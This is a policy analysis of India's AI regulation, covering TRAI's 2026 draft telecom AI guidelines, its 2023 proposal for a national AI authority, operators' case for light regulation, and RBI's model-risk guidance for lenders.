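| Innovation over restraint | None | Supervised trials, or lighter duties for low-risk systems |
| Fairness and equity | Checks for fair results before use | Which groups, languages or regions to test |
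| Accountability | Board-approved policy, an approving officer, incident reports, responsibility for vendors' systems | A share of responsibility for the vendor |
| Understandable by design | None | Telling customers when AI made a decision, and why |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Assessments, monitoring, yearly review, incident investigation | Limits on energy or resource use |

The lack of a duty on trust hardly matters, since trust results from the other principles. "Innovation over restraint" is advice to regulators, so it is hard to see how an operator could breach it. TRAI can say it followed the advice by banning no use of AI and by not requiring its own permission before a launch. It could have gone further with the sandboxes the committee recommended. These are supervised trials in which a company gets some legal immunity in return for publishing what it tested and what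 went wrong.

The gap on understandability is serious. Nothing reported from the draft would require operators to tell customers that an AI system had blocked a number or rejected a SIM application, or to explain how to challenge the decision. The draft also does not seem to require the public risk reports that the committee asked companies for. The official statement on the draft lists most of the principles but covers understandability only with an "etc.", perhaps only to save space. Lahoti himself listed transparency in September among the things that build consumers' trust.

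If an operator explains exactly why its filter flagged a caller, spammers will learn how to avoid the filter. But a text message saying that an automated system blocked the number, with a way to appeal, would reveal very little. The message would also help with TRAI's planned database of harm to users, because customers could then say that their complaint was about AI.

The match on fairness depends on what operators choose to test. The committee was especially concerned about marginalised communities. In telecom, this might mean checking whether a fraud model flags migrant workers more often because they change SIM cards and locations more than other people. An operator that looked only at average error rates across all its customers could report a fair result and miss this disparity.

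TRAI departs from the committee on accountability, which has the most duties attached to it. The committee wanted each company's responsibility to depend on its role and the care it took. TRAI's draft applies only to operators and would hold them responsible whatever the vendor did, so TRAI alone cannot provide the graded liability the committee asked for.

The draft follows the guidelines closely in one respect. The committee said that systems for handling complaints should be separate from the database of AI incidents, and TRAI proposes separate databases for incidents and for harm to users.

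In the LiveLaw article published on 24 November, Rai calls the draft a roadmap and begins by linking it to the seven principles. The roadmap claim has some merit. Before the TRAI draft, the national guidelines required telecom companies to do very little by a set deadline or in a set form. Other regulators could copy the draft's board-approved policy, risk classes and graded incident reports without much trouble.

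However, the RBI committee whose principles the national guidelines adapted had already proposed much of that structure, including board-approved AI policies, yearly reviews, oversight of vendors and a tiered system for reporting AI failures. TRAI's draft looks a lot like those proposals applied to phone companies. If India does have a roadmap for AI rules, this banking committee probably wrote most of it in August 2025. A regulator that copied TRAI's draft as it stands would also omit a duty to explain decisions, and that omission would matter even more to a patient or a student than to someone with a blocked phone.

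## The case for a statutory AI authority

A little over three years before its October 2026 draft guidelines on AI in telecom, TRAI told the government that it made little sense to have AI rules for that sector alone. It wanted a single statutory authority to regulate AI in every sector, with binding duties for the riskiest uses.

### How a telecom question became a national one

TRAI's work began with a narrow request from DoT, which asked in June 2019 how AI and big data could improve the quality of phone services, the management of radio spectrum, and the security and reliability of networks. TRAI held an online conference in August 2020 and published a consultation paper two years later. It later said the delay arose because AI was still evolving and the regulator had to study practice abroad, where rules were also at an early stage.

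In its 2022 *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*, TRAI acknowledged that DoT's questions were mainly about telecom. It widened the inquiry because future networks could supply computing power, storage and data to AI in other industries. That is more a reason to promote AI in those industries than to regulate it. But TRAI also asked whether India needed a body to check compliance with AI requirements, either for telecom or for all sectors, and hinted at its own view by writing that "it seems there will be need of a new law".

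Twenty-two respondents sent comments, and many thought regulation premature. Comments closed on 14 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When TRAI finished its recommendations in July 2023, it cited ChatGPT as a reason the debate over regulation had picked up. It also quoted an open letter from that March in which thousands of people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This change in the debate may be why TRAI went well beyond what many respondents wanted.

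### The authority TRAI wanted

In its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), TRAI called on the government to "immediately" set up an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI).

AIDAI would have had the power to make regulations on AI. It would have defined the principles of responsible AI and decided which applied to which uses. It would also have written a model governance framework for organisations and model codes of ethics for different sectors, and it could have run sandboxes for testing AI products.

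TRAI was much vaguer about enforcement. Its list of functions for AIDAI includes "making recommendations on the enforcement framework", which suggests someone else would have decided how to punish violations. The list does not include the power to inspect a company, fine it or take a system out of use. Parliament could have added such powers, but as TRAI described it, AIDAI would have written binding rules with no stated consequence for breaking them.

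Eight of the authority's twelve advisory tasks concerned data because AIDAI grew out of the Data Digitization and Monetization Council, which TRAI had proposed in November 2022. The council's main job would have been to get more of India's data digitised, shared and sold. TRAI then added AI regulation to the council's work and renamed it. The combination was awkward because the body responsible for getting hospital records into a shared pool would also have decided how strictly to regulate the AI that companies trained on them.

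TRAI also recommended that the government give it AIDAI's work, arguing that too many statutory bodies confuse the sector. This would have required amendments to the TRAI Act, according to a summary in Legal 500 by the law firm Majmudar & Partners. The proposal had some merit because TRAI already had staff, offices and long experience of public consultation. But TRAI had an obvious interest in recommending itself, and RBI seems unlikely to have accepted AI rules for banks from a telecom regulator. The plan would also have made MeitY the ministry responsible for AI, while TRAI usually deals with DoT.

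A separate "multi-stakeholder body" would have advised the authority. Six of its seats would have gone to ministries and departments, including DoT, MeitY and the Ministry of Home Affairs, four to industry, and two to academic or research institutes. The remaining members would have been a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and up to two others. TRAI reserved no seat for consumer groups, or for RBI and SEBI, which regulate industries the new rules would have covered. But it wanted the law to require AIDAI to consult openly on all its regulatory decisions.

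### Binding duties for high-risk uses

TRAI wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk. Its examples of high-risk uses came from law enforcement, education, employment, credit and healthcare. High-risk systems would have had to meet requirements before deployment. Limited-risk systems would have had lighter duties, and the least risky systems few or none.

TRAI illustrated this with a table of five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. An AI system for public health would have to satisfy all five, including fairness, safety and accountability, while a chatbot would need only transparency and explainability. TRAI described the table as a suggestion and left the details to AIDAI.

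TRAI wrote that nobody should deploy high-risk systems "without being fully sure that they are safe and ethical". No hospital is that sure about its existing equipment, so a regulation would have needed a less demanding test, such as a maximum error rate or evidence that the system does better than the staff it assists.

The principles would have applied from design and development through deployment and later changes. AIDAI could therefore have made rules for a software firm that was still building its fraud model. It is less clear how the plan would have treated the developer of a general language model, who may not know whether a customer will use the model to write advertisements or assess loan applications.

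### Why TRAI wanted to cover every sector

In its covering letter, TRAI (2023) told the Ministry of Communications that a framework for telecom "cannot be treated in isolation", because AI would also affect healthcare, finance, transport, education and agriculture. In the full recommendations, TRAI added that many AI risks, from biased algorithms to "existential risks from future super-intelligence", fall outside any existing agency's jurisdiction.

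Bias only partly supports the case for a statutory authority, since RBI can deal with a bank whose lending model treats women unfairly. The point about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is stronger, because any danger from such a system would come from the system itself, regardless of whether a phone company or a bank had bought it.

TRAI knew of other ways to regulate AI. In 2021, NITI Aayog had suggested that existing regulators continue to oversee AI in their own fields "for the time being", advised by an independent council. Britain had chosen to have existing regulators apply shared principles, without a new law. India's 2025 guidelines are close to both approaches. TRAI instead proposed a model closer to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft.

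TRAI argued at some length against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, mainly because governments cannot enforce voluntary promises and can hardly check whether companies keep them. It said much less about why existing regulators could not regulate AI. Some AI risks cross sectors, but this doesn't show that one authority must handle all of them. The government could have given sector regulators stronger powers and created a smaller body for the remaining risks.

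### What happened to the proposal

DoT had requested the advice, but the proposal needed action from MeitY, the only ministry that could have taken the lead on a law for all sectors. This split between ministries had caused delay before. TRAI issued recommendations on telecom data privacy in July 2018, but DoT did not forward them to MeitY until September 2020.

In July 2023 Businessworld reported that MeitY was discussing similar rules for its planned Digital India Bill, which was meant to replace the Information Technology Act. Those discussions do not seem to have produced a new law, since the national guidelines still relied on the old Act in November 2025.

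In August 2025 Lahoti said the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to the news agency ANI's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025). Lokmat Times reported that he pointed to MeitY's projects with research bodies on testing AI and making it trustworthy.

MeitY described those projects to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, whose report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) lists eight from the first round, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and algorithm auditing. TEC is a partner in three of them. When the committee asked how MeitY would deal with algorithmic bias, the ministry cited this research and the planned AI Safety Institute. An AI authority would find the tools useful, but a fairness test does not help a rejected job applicant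 if no company is required to run it.

More than two and a half years after TRAI first proposed the data council in a November 2022 paper, DoT returned two of the paper's sub-recommendations for reconsideration, as TRAI's *Response to DoT's Back Reference dated 29.08.2025* (2025) shows. Both concerned the sharing of telecom customers' data, and TRAI stood by the one on linking telecom records to a financial data-sharing network, according to the news site Storyboard18. TRAI's covering letter does not mention the council, so it is unclear from the letter whether DoT accepted that idea, dropped it or left it to MeitY.

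Most of TRAI's advice does not face long delays. Its online tally, *Telecom*, covers 510 sub-recommendations made between 2019–20 and 2023–24. The government had accepted 329 and was still considering 39. The tally does not list the AI proposals separately, but if they were still under review, they were in a small minority.

The national guidelines came closest to answering the 2023 plan for AIDAI. Their advice against a separate AI law amounts to a refusal for now, although it was not a formal decision. Parts of the plan survived in weaker forms as the guidelines' coordinating group, expert committee and safety institute. The main part missing is a body that can make binding AI rules for every sector.

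### TRAI's later position

Lahoti made his clearest statement on regulation on 20 February 2026, at a session TRAI organised alongside the AI Impact Summit. He said low-risk uses of AI could rely on self-regulation, but high-risk uses, especially those that directly affect consumers, needed stronger duties on transparency, explainability and human oversight.

According to the transcript in Digital Watch, Lahoti described the 2023 recommendations as proposing a risk-based framework "for AI in telecom". This was a significant change, since TRAI had insisted in 2023 on a framework for all sectors. He also left out the statutory authority. He may have been shortening his account for a telecom audience, but the shorter version fits the government's policy much better.

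He spoke again on 14 September, at an event held by the mobile operators' association COAI. This time he warned against both overly prescriptive rules and ignoring a new technology until it causes problems, The Pioneer reported. He preferred to focus on "outcomes and risks", and said regulation should not tie companies to one technical design.

The October draft only partly follows these speeches. For high-risk uses, it includes the human oversight that Lahoti wanted, but not the transparency and explainability. Its rules for low-risk systems are stricter than self-regulation. It also deals mostly with procedures, whereas a rule based on outcomes might limit how many legitimate callers a spam filter may block, or how long an operator may take to reconnect them.

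TRAI's treatment of chatbots has almost reversed since 2023. Its earlier table would have required a low-risk chatbot only to be transparent and explainable. Under the October draft, the same chatbot would need approval, fairness checks and human oversight, but the operator apparently would not have to tell customers that they were talking to a machine.

The October draft deals with network failures better than TRAI's 2023 proposal, which called for binding duties for high-risk uses that "directly impact humans". Software that moves traffic between radio cells might not have qualified, because it acts on equipment and affects people only indirectly. The new draft makes operators consider a system's importance to the network as well as its effect on consumers.

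The draft is legally compatible with the 2023 plan, because guidelines for operators would not stop Parliament from creating AIDAI, and TRAI had expected the authority to work with sector regulators. The draft could later become the telecom part of a wider system. Politically, however, it is a substitute for AIDAI, because ministers can cite it as evidence that existing regulators are coping. TRAI does not appear to have withdrawn its 2023 advice, but it no longer treats national rules as a precondition for telecom rules.

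### The argument today

The case for an independent authority has grown stronger since 2023 because MeitY now promotes AI on a large scale. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. About 205 million rupees of this, or 0.2%, is for "Safe & Trusted AI", according to the budget in the report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies.

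The AI Safety Institute's place inside the mission is more worrying than its small budget, which does not prove neglect because safety research can cost much less than computer chips. The mission's stated aim is to make India a global leader in AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a language model funded by the mission a month before its launch, MeitY would have to decide whether to delay its own project. An independent authority would have less to lose from a delay.

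When Parliament created TRAI in 1997, DoT ran most of India's phone lines and also set the rules for its new private competitors. A separate regulator made it easier for those companies to trust the rules. The same reasoning would count against TRAI's design for AIDAI, which would have promoted the sharing and sale of data while regulating what companies did with it. A new proposal should leave that promotion to MeitY.

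The government's own use of AI adds to the case. The parliamentary report describes an app that the state of Assam built to record school attendance. It has led to the removal of 400,000 "ghost students", names on the rolls that belong to no real child, which saved money on meals, uniforms and textbooks. This is a sensible use of public money if the records are right, but if one in a thousand removals were a mistake, a rate chosen only for illustration, 400 real children would lose those benefits. The state government built the app and gains from the savings, so an outside body would be better placed to check it for errors.

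Lahoti's September speech contains another argument for a wider authority, although he did not use it that way. He said a fraud may begin with a phone call, continue on a digital platform and end in a payment. Each institution sees only part of what the victim experiences as one event. If a criminal used AI to run such a fraud, TRAI could examine the call and RBI the payment, but neither would naturally see the whole scheme. Lahoti asked for better coordination, which might be enough. An authority would be more useful if companies refused to share records, because a law could require them to.

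Some in the government are also interested in a wider law. The unified legal framework that Aryan reported on in April could lead to an authority, or only to a statute that existing bodies enforce. MeitY's overdue consultation paper may show which the ministry prefers.

### Cost, overlap and speed

The cost objection is that India would have to pay for a new office and find engineers who can examine advanced AI systems, whom private companies can pay far more. If the authority hired a few dozen of them, RBI, SEBI and TRAI might have trouble finding any. But under the present approach, every regulator would need its own experts. A shared technical staff that tested models for all three would probably cost less than three separate teams. The AI Safety Institute could provide that staff without a new law, as long as regulators and companies cooperated.

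Overlap with existing regulators is harder to avoid. Some respondents to TRAI's consultation warned that overlapping bodies would "add avoidable costs and complexities", and one preferred a coordination mechanism to a regulator. A bank using a fraud model could already answer to RBI for its lending and to the Data Protection Board for its use of personal data. AIDAI, the AI authority TRAI proposed, would have been a third body with an interest in the same model. TRAI expected it to collaborate with sector regulators but gave no rule for settling disagreements between them.

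A narrower authority would reduce the problem. It could regulate AI developers, government departments and industries that have no regulator of their own, while TRAI continued to regulate operators and RBI continued to regulate banks. It could also set common definitions, so that TRAI and RBI meant the same thing by an "incident". The fraud model's developer would answer to the authority for how it built and tested the model, and the bank and the operator would answer to their usual regulators for how they used it. Some disputes would remain, for example when a bank had retrained the model on its own customers' data. But this would be a much smaller change than TRAI's plan, and RBI would have less reason to resist it.

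The speed at which AI changes is a good reason to keep technical details out of an Act, but a weaker reason not to create an authority. Parliament could set the authority's powers and let it revise the details, as TRAI already does with its spam rules.

An Act would still have to define AI, and TRAI's attempt shows how difficult this is. Its 2023 recommendations described AI as a set of technologies that approximate "some aspect of human cognition and learning". Under that wording, a company could dispute whether an old spam filter with fixed rules was AI. A law could avoid much of this difficulty by applying to important automated decisions, such as cutting off a phone line or refusing a loan, whatever kind of software made them. Lahoti's preference for technology-neutral rules is consistent with this approach.

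The likely delay is a bigger problem for supporters of an authority. TRAI took four years to answer DoT's original question, and the rules for the 2023 data protection law were still not in place two years later. If an AI law took as long, an Act passed in 2027 might not apply until 2029 or later. Even supporters of a national authority therefore have good reason to want TRAI's telecom guidelines in the meantime, with clearer duties to customers than the October draft seems to contain.

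## The operators' case for light regulation

In 2022, telecom operators and their association told TRAI that AI was too new for rules of its own and that existing laws covered most of the risks. TRAI went against the advice of much of the industry when it proposed a national AI authority in 2023. The 2022 comments remain the fullest public account of the industry's position, because no operator or industry body appears to have published a response to the October 2026 draft.

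Responses to the draft may not be online yet, since TRAI extended the deadline for comments. The 2022 comments are a poor guide to what they will contain. Operators were then answering a broad paper on whether AI needed a regulator, whereas they are now responding to a list of specific duties. They also wrote in early November 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

### What Jio wanted

Reliance Jio (2022), the largest mobile operator, told TRAI that "there is no need for creation of a specific AI regulator". It wanted existing regulators, including TRAI, to deal with AI in their own fields, but only after India had a data protection law and a framework for non-personal data, such as aggregated traffic statistics. It would then accept "light touch" rules whose strictness depended on the risk of each use.

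Jio also proposed an expert body to write principles and advise regulators, with members from industry, universities and government but no statutory powers. Under TRAI's 2023 plan, Udayavani reported, such a body would have advised a statutory authority. The national guidelines of 2025 are much closer to Jio's proposal. Jio also accepted that telecom rules might follow later if an assessment showed a need for them, which makes it harder for Jio to object in principle to TRAI writing some now.

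Jio proposed leaving a lot to companies' judgment, though it did not propose that they regulate themselves entirely. Certification of AI products would be voluntary, and private companies would not have to buy from an approved list of suppliers. They would also decide whether to reward outsiders who found privacy flaws.

Although Jio opposed a regulator, it accepted several good practices. It said people should be involved in high-risk uses of AI, and companies should document data and decisions so that they could trace mistakes. It also said AI systems should have a fallback, such as switching to fixed rules or asking a human operator before continuing. Its 2022 principles included transparency and explainability, while TRAI's 2026 draft appears to impose no duty on either. Jio's principles therefore went further on explaining decisions, though it is much easier for a company to endorse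 a principle than to comply with a duty.

### COAI and the other operators

The mobile operators' association, COAI (2022), used several of the same passages as Jio almost word for word, but it reached the harsher conclusion that "NO compliance requirement should be proposed on the industry". It opposed having any existing or new body check how telecom companies used AI. It said that if Parliament eventually passed a law for all sectors, the government could then review whether telecom needed anything more.

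COAI argued that AI was a general computing tool, "not a telecom service or a connectivity solution", and that operators used it mainly to run their own networks more efficiently. It added that deployment was at too early a stage to pose any risk of market failure.

Some of the operators' case was overconfident. COAI said that biased data would not be a problem in telecom, but a few paragraphs later it explained how biased data produces a biased model. Jio was more candid and acknowledged that wrong decisions by AI could exclude people from services.

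Airtel and Vodafone Idea also commented, both saying it was too early to predict whether AI would make their networks more efficient, while Jio saw wide opportunities, according to w.media's *India’s Telecos Split Over AI & Big Data Benefits*, which cited the trade site ET Telecom. The operators disagreed about how useful AI would be, so their comments give little indication of how Airtel or Vodafone Idea would view a duty to have an officer approve each system.

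### Whether it is still too early

Much of the 2022 case depended on AI being new to telecom, and that argument is much weaker now. In January 2026 TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, called AI "not merely" an efficiency tool but a "foundational capability" for networks that had become too complex to manage by conventional means, according to Outlook Business' *AI, Telecom Infra Vital For Each Other*. The industry's own conduct supports his claim, although a regulator has an obvious interest in making it.

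When TRAI proposed changes to its spam rules in March 2026, COAI (2026) responded with an alternative framework built on the AI spam detection that operators already run. Offering AI as a way to meet a regulator's goals is hard to reconcile with calling the technology too immature for any compliance duty, though COAI could still argue that spam detection is mature and other uses are not.

The kind of data involved has changed too. In 2022 Jio said companies were using AI on non-personal or aggregate data "without any concerns or potential risks". Free Press Journal reported that Jio and Airtel now use AI to identify customers and prevent fraud. Both tasks require data about individuals.

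COAI also wanted regulators to step in only after a "demonstratable market failure" that hurt consumers and clearly came from AI. This is a reasonable test for a rule that restricts what companies may do, but hardly anyone outside an operator could tell whether it had been met, because a customer whose number stops working cannot see that a model blocked it. The incident records in TRAI's draft would supply the missing evidence. Someone who fully accepted COAI's test would therefore have good reason to support the record-keeping and oppose most of the rest of the draft.

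Industry figures have shown some interest in such records. Panellists at TRAI's session during the AI Impact Summit in February called for common standards and a database of AI incidents, according to Goemkarponn, a Goa news site. A Vodafone representative sat on a panel that discussed customer trust, but the site does not identify the panellists who made these proposals, so they cannot count as an operator's position.

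### Rules that already apply

Jio argued in 2022 that operators already had to follow licence conditions and rules on consumer protection, data, cybersecurity and competition, and that these would deal with most risks in telecom. Jio's list could also include TRAI's quality-of-service rules, which set minimum standards for network performance.

The operators' argument is fairly convincing on privacy and security. An operator that leaks location records can be penalized whether or not AI was involved, and the draft's requirement to handle data lawfully mostly repeats an existing obligation. Operators may also have to report the same failure to more than one body. The wait that Jio and COAI asked for is partly over, since Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023.

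The argument is much less convincing for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an operator's fraud model wrongly blocks 5,000 numbers. Nobody has stolen any data, and the rest of the network works normally, so a company with 200 million customers would see almost no change in its service-quality figures. The customers can complain one by one, but none of the rules Jio listed clearly requires the operator to test the model first or look for the pattern afterwards.

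TRAI is concerned about drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which existing rules may also miss. Security rules presumably cover many deliberate attacks, but drift may not violate any rule until service fails. The draft's checks are meant to detect it before then.

The draft's risk classes do not help with duplication, because they are based on how much damage a failure could do, regardless of whether another rule already covers that damage. TRAI could address duplication separately by letting operators reuse security audits or privacy assessments they have already done for someone else.

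### Approval and the speed of automation

The draft is open to the objection that approving each system would slow down network automation. The objection deserves an answer even though the 2022 comments do not raise it, since nobody had proposed such approvals then. COAI came closest when it warned against imposing rules before any harm had occurred, and against "blanket restrictions" on how companies implement algorithms.

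Automation is valuable to a network because software can act in seconds. Jio described networks that configure, monitor and diagnose themselves. The software would be of little use if an engineer had to approve each action.

Under the draft, an officer inside the company approves a system only once, before use, and the system can then make millions of decisions. A few weeks of testing is a short delay for a new traffic system that an operator will run for years, and most careful companies would do it anyway.

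Updates are a more serious problem. If every update counted as a modification, a company with 200 AI systems, each updated once a month, would have to complete 2,400 sets of assessments a year, or about ten every working day. Staff with that workload would soon copy the previous month's form. Prokerala reported that TRAI has said the guidelines will increase "clarity, predictability and accountability", but operators cannot predict much until TRAI defines "modification".

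Delay can also hurt customers. If scammers found a way to get 1% of the nearly 400 million daily spam calls and messages past the filters, a two-day wait for an assessment would let through about 8 million. None of the reports on the draft mentions an exception for urgent fixes. A sensible exception would let an operator install the fix at once and assess it within a few days, as long as engineers could restore the old version.

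The risk classes could solve this if low-risk systems got quick approval and dangerous ones got slow approval. Jio asked for roughly that in 2022, when it said a "one-size-fits-all approach is not sustainable". TRAI has adopted the classes but attached few visible consequences to them. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms, holds operators responsible*, suggests that a chatbot for routine queries may count as lower-risk, but also reports that companies would have to check any AI system before deploying it. EconoTimes also says the officer would have to approve each system.

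An operator could use its own policy to make low-risk approvals very short, perhaps with a one-page form covering a whole family of chatbots. If TRAI accepts this, it should say so in the final text. Otherwise, a cautious compliance department will probably review every system as strictly as one that runs the network.

Lahoti would probably respond to complaints about speed by repeating what he said at a COAI event in September, where The Pioneer reported him saying that automation should improve outcomes "without obscuring accountability". This is a good answer for software that can switch off a town's mobile service, but a weak reason for an officer to sign off a new greeting in a billing chatbot.

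### Models that operators cannot inspect

COAI said in 2022 that operators' AI systems would often depend on vendors, and argued that regulators should therefore leave choices about these systems to the industry. It did not claim that operators were unable to examine the systems they bought. Whether operators can do so matters much more now, because the draft would hold them accountable for the results of vendors' AI.

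An operator that licenses a fraud model usually cannot see the model's code or training data. If the vendor built the model on another company's large language model, the vendor may not know much about the training data either. It can seem unfair to hold the operator responsible for a fault it had no way to find.

As reported, the draft requires checks on whether an AI system works, gives fair results and is reliable, but it does not require anyone to read the model's code. An operator can do much of this checking without seeing the code. For example, it could run last month's calls through the model, count how many known customers the model flags, and compare the rate for migrant workers with the rate for everyone else. Jio took a similar view in 2022, when it said explainability "should not aim towards opening of code or technical disclosure" and emphasised documentation and traceable decisions.

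Outside testing is good at finding common errors, but it often misses rare ones, such as a failure that occurs only when a cyclone and a software update coincide. It will probably also miss weaknesses that attackers discover later. Its results go out of date when a vendor changes a model hosted on its own servers, possibly without the operator noticing.

The risk classes don't support this argument, because they depend on a system's importance and its possible effects. A traffic system built by Jio's own engineers would fall into the same class as an opaque one from a foreign supplier. TRAI could reasonably ask operators to treat a lack of access to test results or update notices as a reason for a higher class. That would give vendors an incentive to provide both, since a high-risk label might make their product harder to sell.

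Jio's proposal for voluntary certification would also help. If an independent laboratory tested a vendor's fraud model once, every operator could use the result as part of its own checks. Small internet providers would benefit most, since they may have no engineers able to test a model. Operators would still need some local testing, because a model that works well in Delhi may do badly on a rural network whose users have different calling habits.

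It is still reasonable to hold operators responsible, because they choose the vendor, decide what the model may do to customers, and can switch it off. If TRAI excused operators whenever a vendor kept its model secret, it would give them a reason to prefer secretive vendors.

### Competitors outside telecom

COAI complained in 2022 that strict licence terms had at times left operators struggling to compete with "non-regulated entities". It wanted any AI rules to focus on outcomes and to be "common to all digital enterprises".

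The October draft does the opposite, because it covers only companies licensed or authorised under the telecom laws. For example, if an operator's AI warns a customer that an incoming call is probably spam, an officer must have approved the system and the operator must record its failures, but the draft imposes no duties on the maker of a phone app that gives the same warning. A small business that loses customers because of a false warning is harmed equally in both cases.

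TRAI's reasons for the draft justify part of this difference. Faulty network software can overload the radio cells around a hospital, which a faulty app cannot do. A customer can quickly delete an app but cannot make calls if the operator blocks their number. Stricter rules for operators are therefore fair for network software and for decisions to cut people off, which competitors outside telecom mostly do not handle.

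The justification fails for customer service and marketing. An operator's chatbot is no more dangerous than an online shop's, and software that picks which data pack to advertise is much like software that picks which shoes to advertise. The draft could meet COAI's objection here if its lowest risk class carried almost no duties, but it does not go that far. Digital Watch reports that in February TRAI favoured a similar approach, self-regulation, for low-risk uses.

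TRAI cannot remove the inequality by extending its guidelines, because it has no authority over most of the other companies. It can only lighten the duties on operators or ask the government for a law that covers everyone. COAI's demand for common rules therefore leads towards the kind of national AI law that COAI and Jio both called premature in 2022. COAI could avoid this conflict by opposing AI rules for any industry until harm appears, which was roughly its position in 2022. That position would be hard to defend in 2026, when its members use AI hundreds of millions of times a day to decide which calls and messages get through.

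## What the financial and other sector regulators have done

RBI, the central bank, published its first draft rules in August 2024, more than two years before TRAI's draft and fifteen months before the national guidelines. It issued a first set of final guidance on 3 December 2026, five weeks after TRAI's draft. SEBI, the securities regulator, opened a consultation in June 2025 but has yet to issue its guidelines. The insurance regulator has set up a study group. TRAI's draft is therefore part of a pattern, though a narrow one, since the other regulators in it all work in finance.

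### RBI's first draft, on lending

RBI's *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024) dealt with the models that lenders use to choose borrowers, price loans and estimate losses. It did not mention AI, but it defined a credit risk model as any quantitative method that turns data into an output for credit decisions, which would have covered both a twenty-year-old scoring formula and a neural network.

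Each lender would have needed a board-approved policy on its models and an inventory of them. A board committee would have had to approve every credit model and any later change to its inputs or assumptions. People independent of the developers would have had to validate each model before use and at least once a year, partly by comparing its past predictions with what borrowers did (back-testing). Lenders would have been "ultimately responsible and accountable" for models they bought, and their vendor contracts would have had to let RBI, or experts it hired, examine those models.

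RBI wrote this draft as an order. It used "shall" throughout, cited RBI's powers under the Banking Regulation Act and other statutes, and gave lenders six months to validate their existing models. RBI does not seem to have brought the draft into force. The draft would have repealed the 2002 chapter on credit risk models, but that chapter stayed in place until the December 2026 guidance replaced it.

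### The FREE-AI committee

In December 2024, RBI appointed a committee specifically on AI, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer science professor. The committee's report, published on 13 August 2025, is known as FREE-AI, short for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The national guidelines adapted the committee's seven principles.

Several of the committee's 26 recommendations would promote AI, including shared data and computing for the financial sector, a sandbox for trials and a fund for Indian models, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector*. To manage risk, the committee recommended board-approved policies and incident reports, similar to those in TRAI's draft. It also wanted lenders to include AI in their audits and product approvals, and to make consumers aware when they are dealing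 with AI, according to FintechBizNews' *7 Sutras For AI Adoption In Financial Sector*. The board-approved policies would cover vendors' liabilities, according to Khaitan & Co (2025).

The report's annexes, on RBI's website, include an outline for a board's AI policy, a sample form for reporting an AI incident, and AI-related additions to RBI's Master Directions, the standing rules that banks must obey. Those additions may be the most practical part of the report, because RBI could use them to make AI duties binding without first deciding what a complete AI rulebook should contain.

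The report is not binding. *Governing the AI elephant*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, observed that banks were adopting the report's advice anyway, "after being nudged no doubt". A bank that expects its supervisor to ask about AI at the next inspection has good reason to write its AI policy early.

### RBI's guidance of December 2026

RBI published a much wider draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. It said it had widened the scope because lenders now used models, including AI, in many parts of their business and no longer only in credit (RBI, 2026). It issued the final guidance on 3 December.

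The Reserve Bank of India's model-risk guidance covers commercial banks, including foreign ones, as well as small finance banks, payments banks, regional rural banks and co-operative banks. It also covers non-bank lenders of every size, state-owned financial institutions, companies that buy bad loans, and companies that keep people's credit records, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The guidance therefore applies to Airtel's payments bank.

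RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), defines "model" broadly. It includes decision rules and spreadsheets that materially affect decisions, whether or not the bank considers them models. For example, a spreadsheet that sets a borrower's interest rate is a model, unlike one that only does sums, which is a tool. This avoids most disputes over what counts as AI, because a bank would also have to manage a filter with fixed rules as a model, and the label "AI" would matter only for some additional safeguards.

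#### Risk tiers

Banks must sort their models into risk tiers and review the tiers at least once a year. EconoTimes reports that the final guidance bases the tiers on a model's materiality and complexity, its potential effects on consumers and the institution, and any regulatory considerations.

The June draft also told banks not to let one factor cancel out another, so a highly material model could not drop to a low tier merely because it was simple. TRAI's draft appears to lack such an instruction. With one, an operator could hardly rate a spam filter as low-risk by averaging its factors. For AI models, the June draft also told banks to consider how heavily they rely on the output and how much autonomy the model has.

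In the June draft, a model's tier also determined how often and how thoroughly a bank validated it, who approved it, how closely staff monitored it, and what back-up the bank kept. TRAI's draft seems to leave nearly all of these choices to the operator.

#### Approval by a board committee

Under the final guidance, the Risk Management Committee of the Board, a group of directors who oversee the bank's main risks, should approve every high-risk model. The June draft let banks delegate approval of other models. This is a sensible retreat from 2024, when RBI wanted a board committee to approve each credit model and each change in its assumptions. At a large bank, that could have taken up most of the directors' time.

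Few directors can judge a neural network themselves, so the quality of their decision will depend mostly on the validation report. The June draft therefore required the validator to be independent of those who built, owned or used the model, and internal auditors to check the whole process. Reports of TRAI's draft mention no similar independence requirement for the officers who approve systems.

#### Validating a vendor's model

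Banks remain accountable for models they buy, and should arrange their own independent validation even if the vendor has supplied a certificate or other assurance. Governor Sanjay Malhotra had likewise said at a banking conference in August that the bank, not the algorithm, would have to answer for a decision, according to *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, a report in Hindi (Raj, 2026).

RBI's rule leaves little room for the kind of certification Jio proposed for telecom. If 200 co-operative banks bought the same fraud model, RBI would expect 200 validations. Much of that work would be repetitive, and many of the banks would have to hire a consultant to do it. Each bank needs to check the model on its own customers, who may, for example, be farmers paid twice a year, but the guidance as reported doesn't let a certificate cover even the general tests.

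To validate a vendor's model, a bank also needs information from the vendor. Under the June draft, banks were to write contracts that gave them enough technical documentation to test the model and gave both the bank and RBI audit rights. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), written for members of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, highlights these terms. They would let RBI examine a software firm that it does not regulate. The reports on TRAI's draft mention no such right, so TRAI would have to rely on whatever information the operator obtained.

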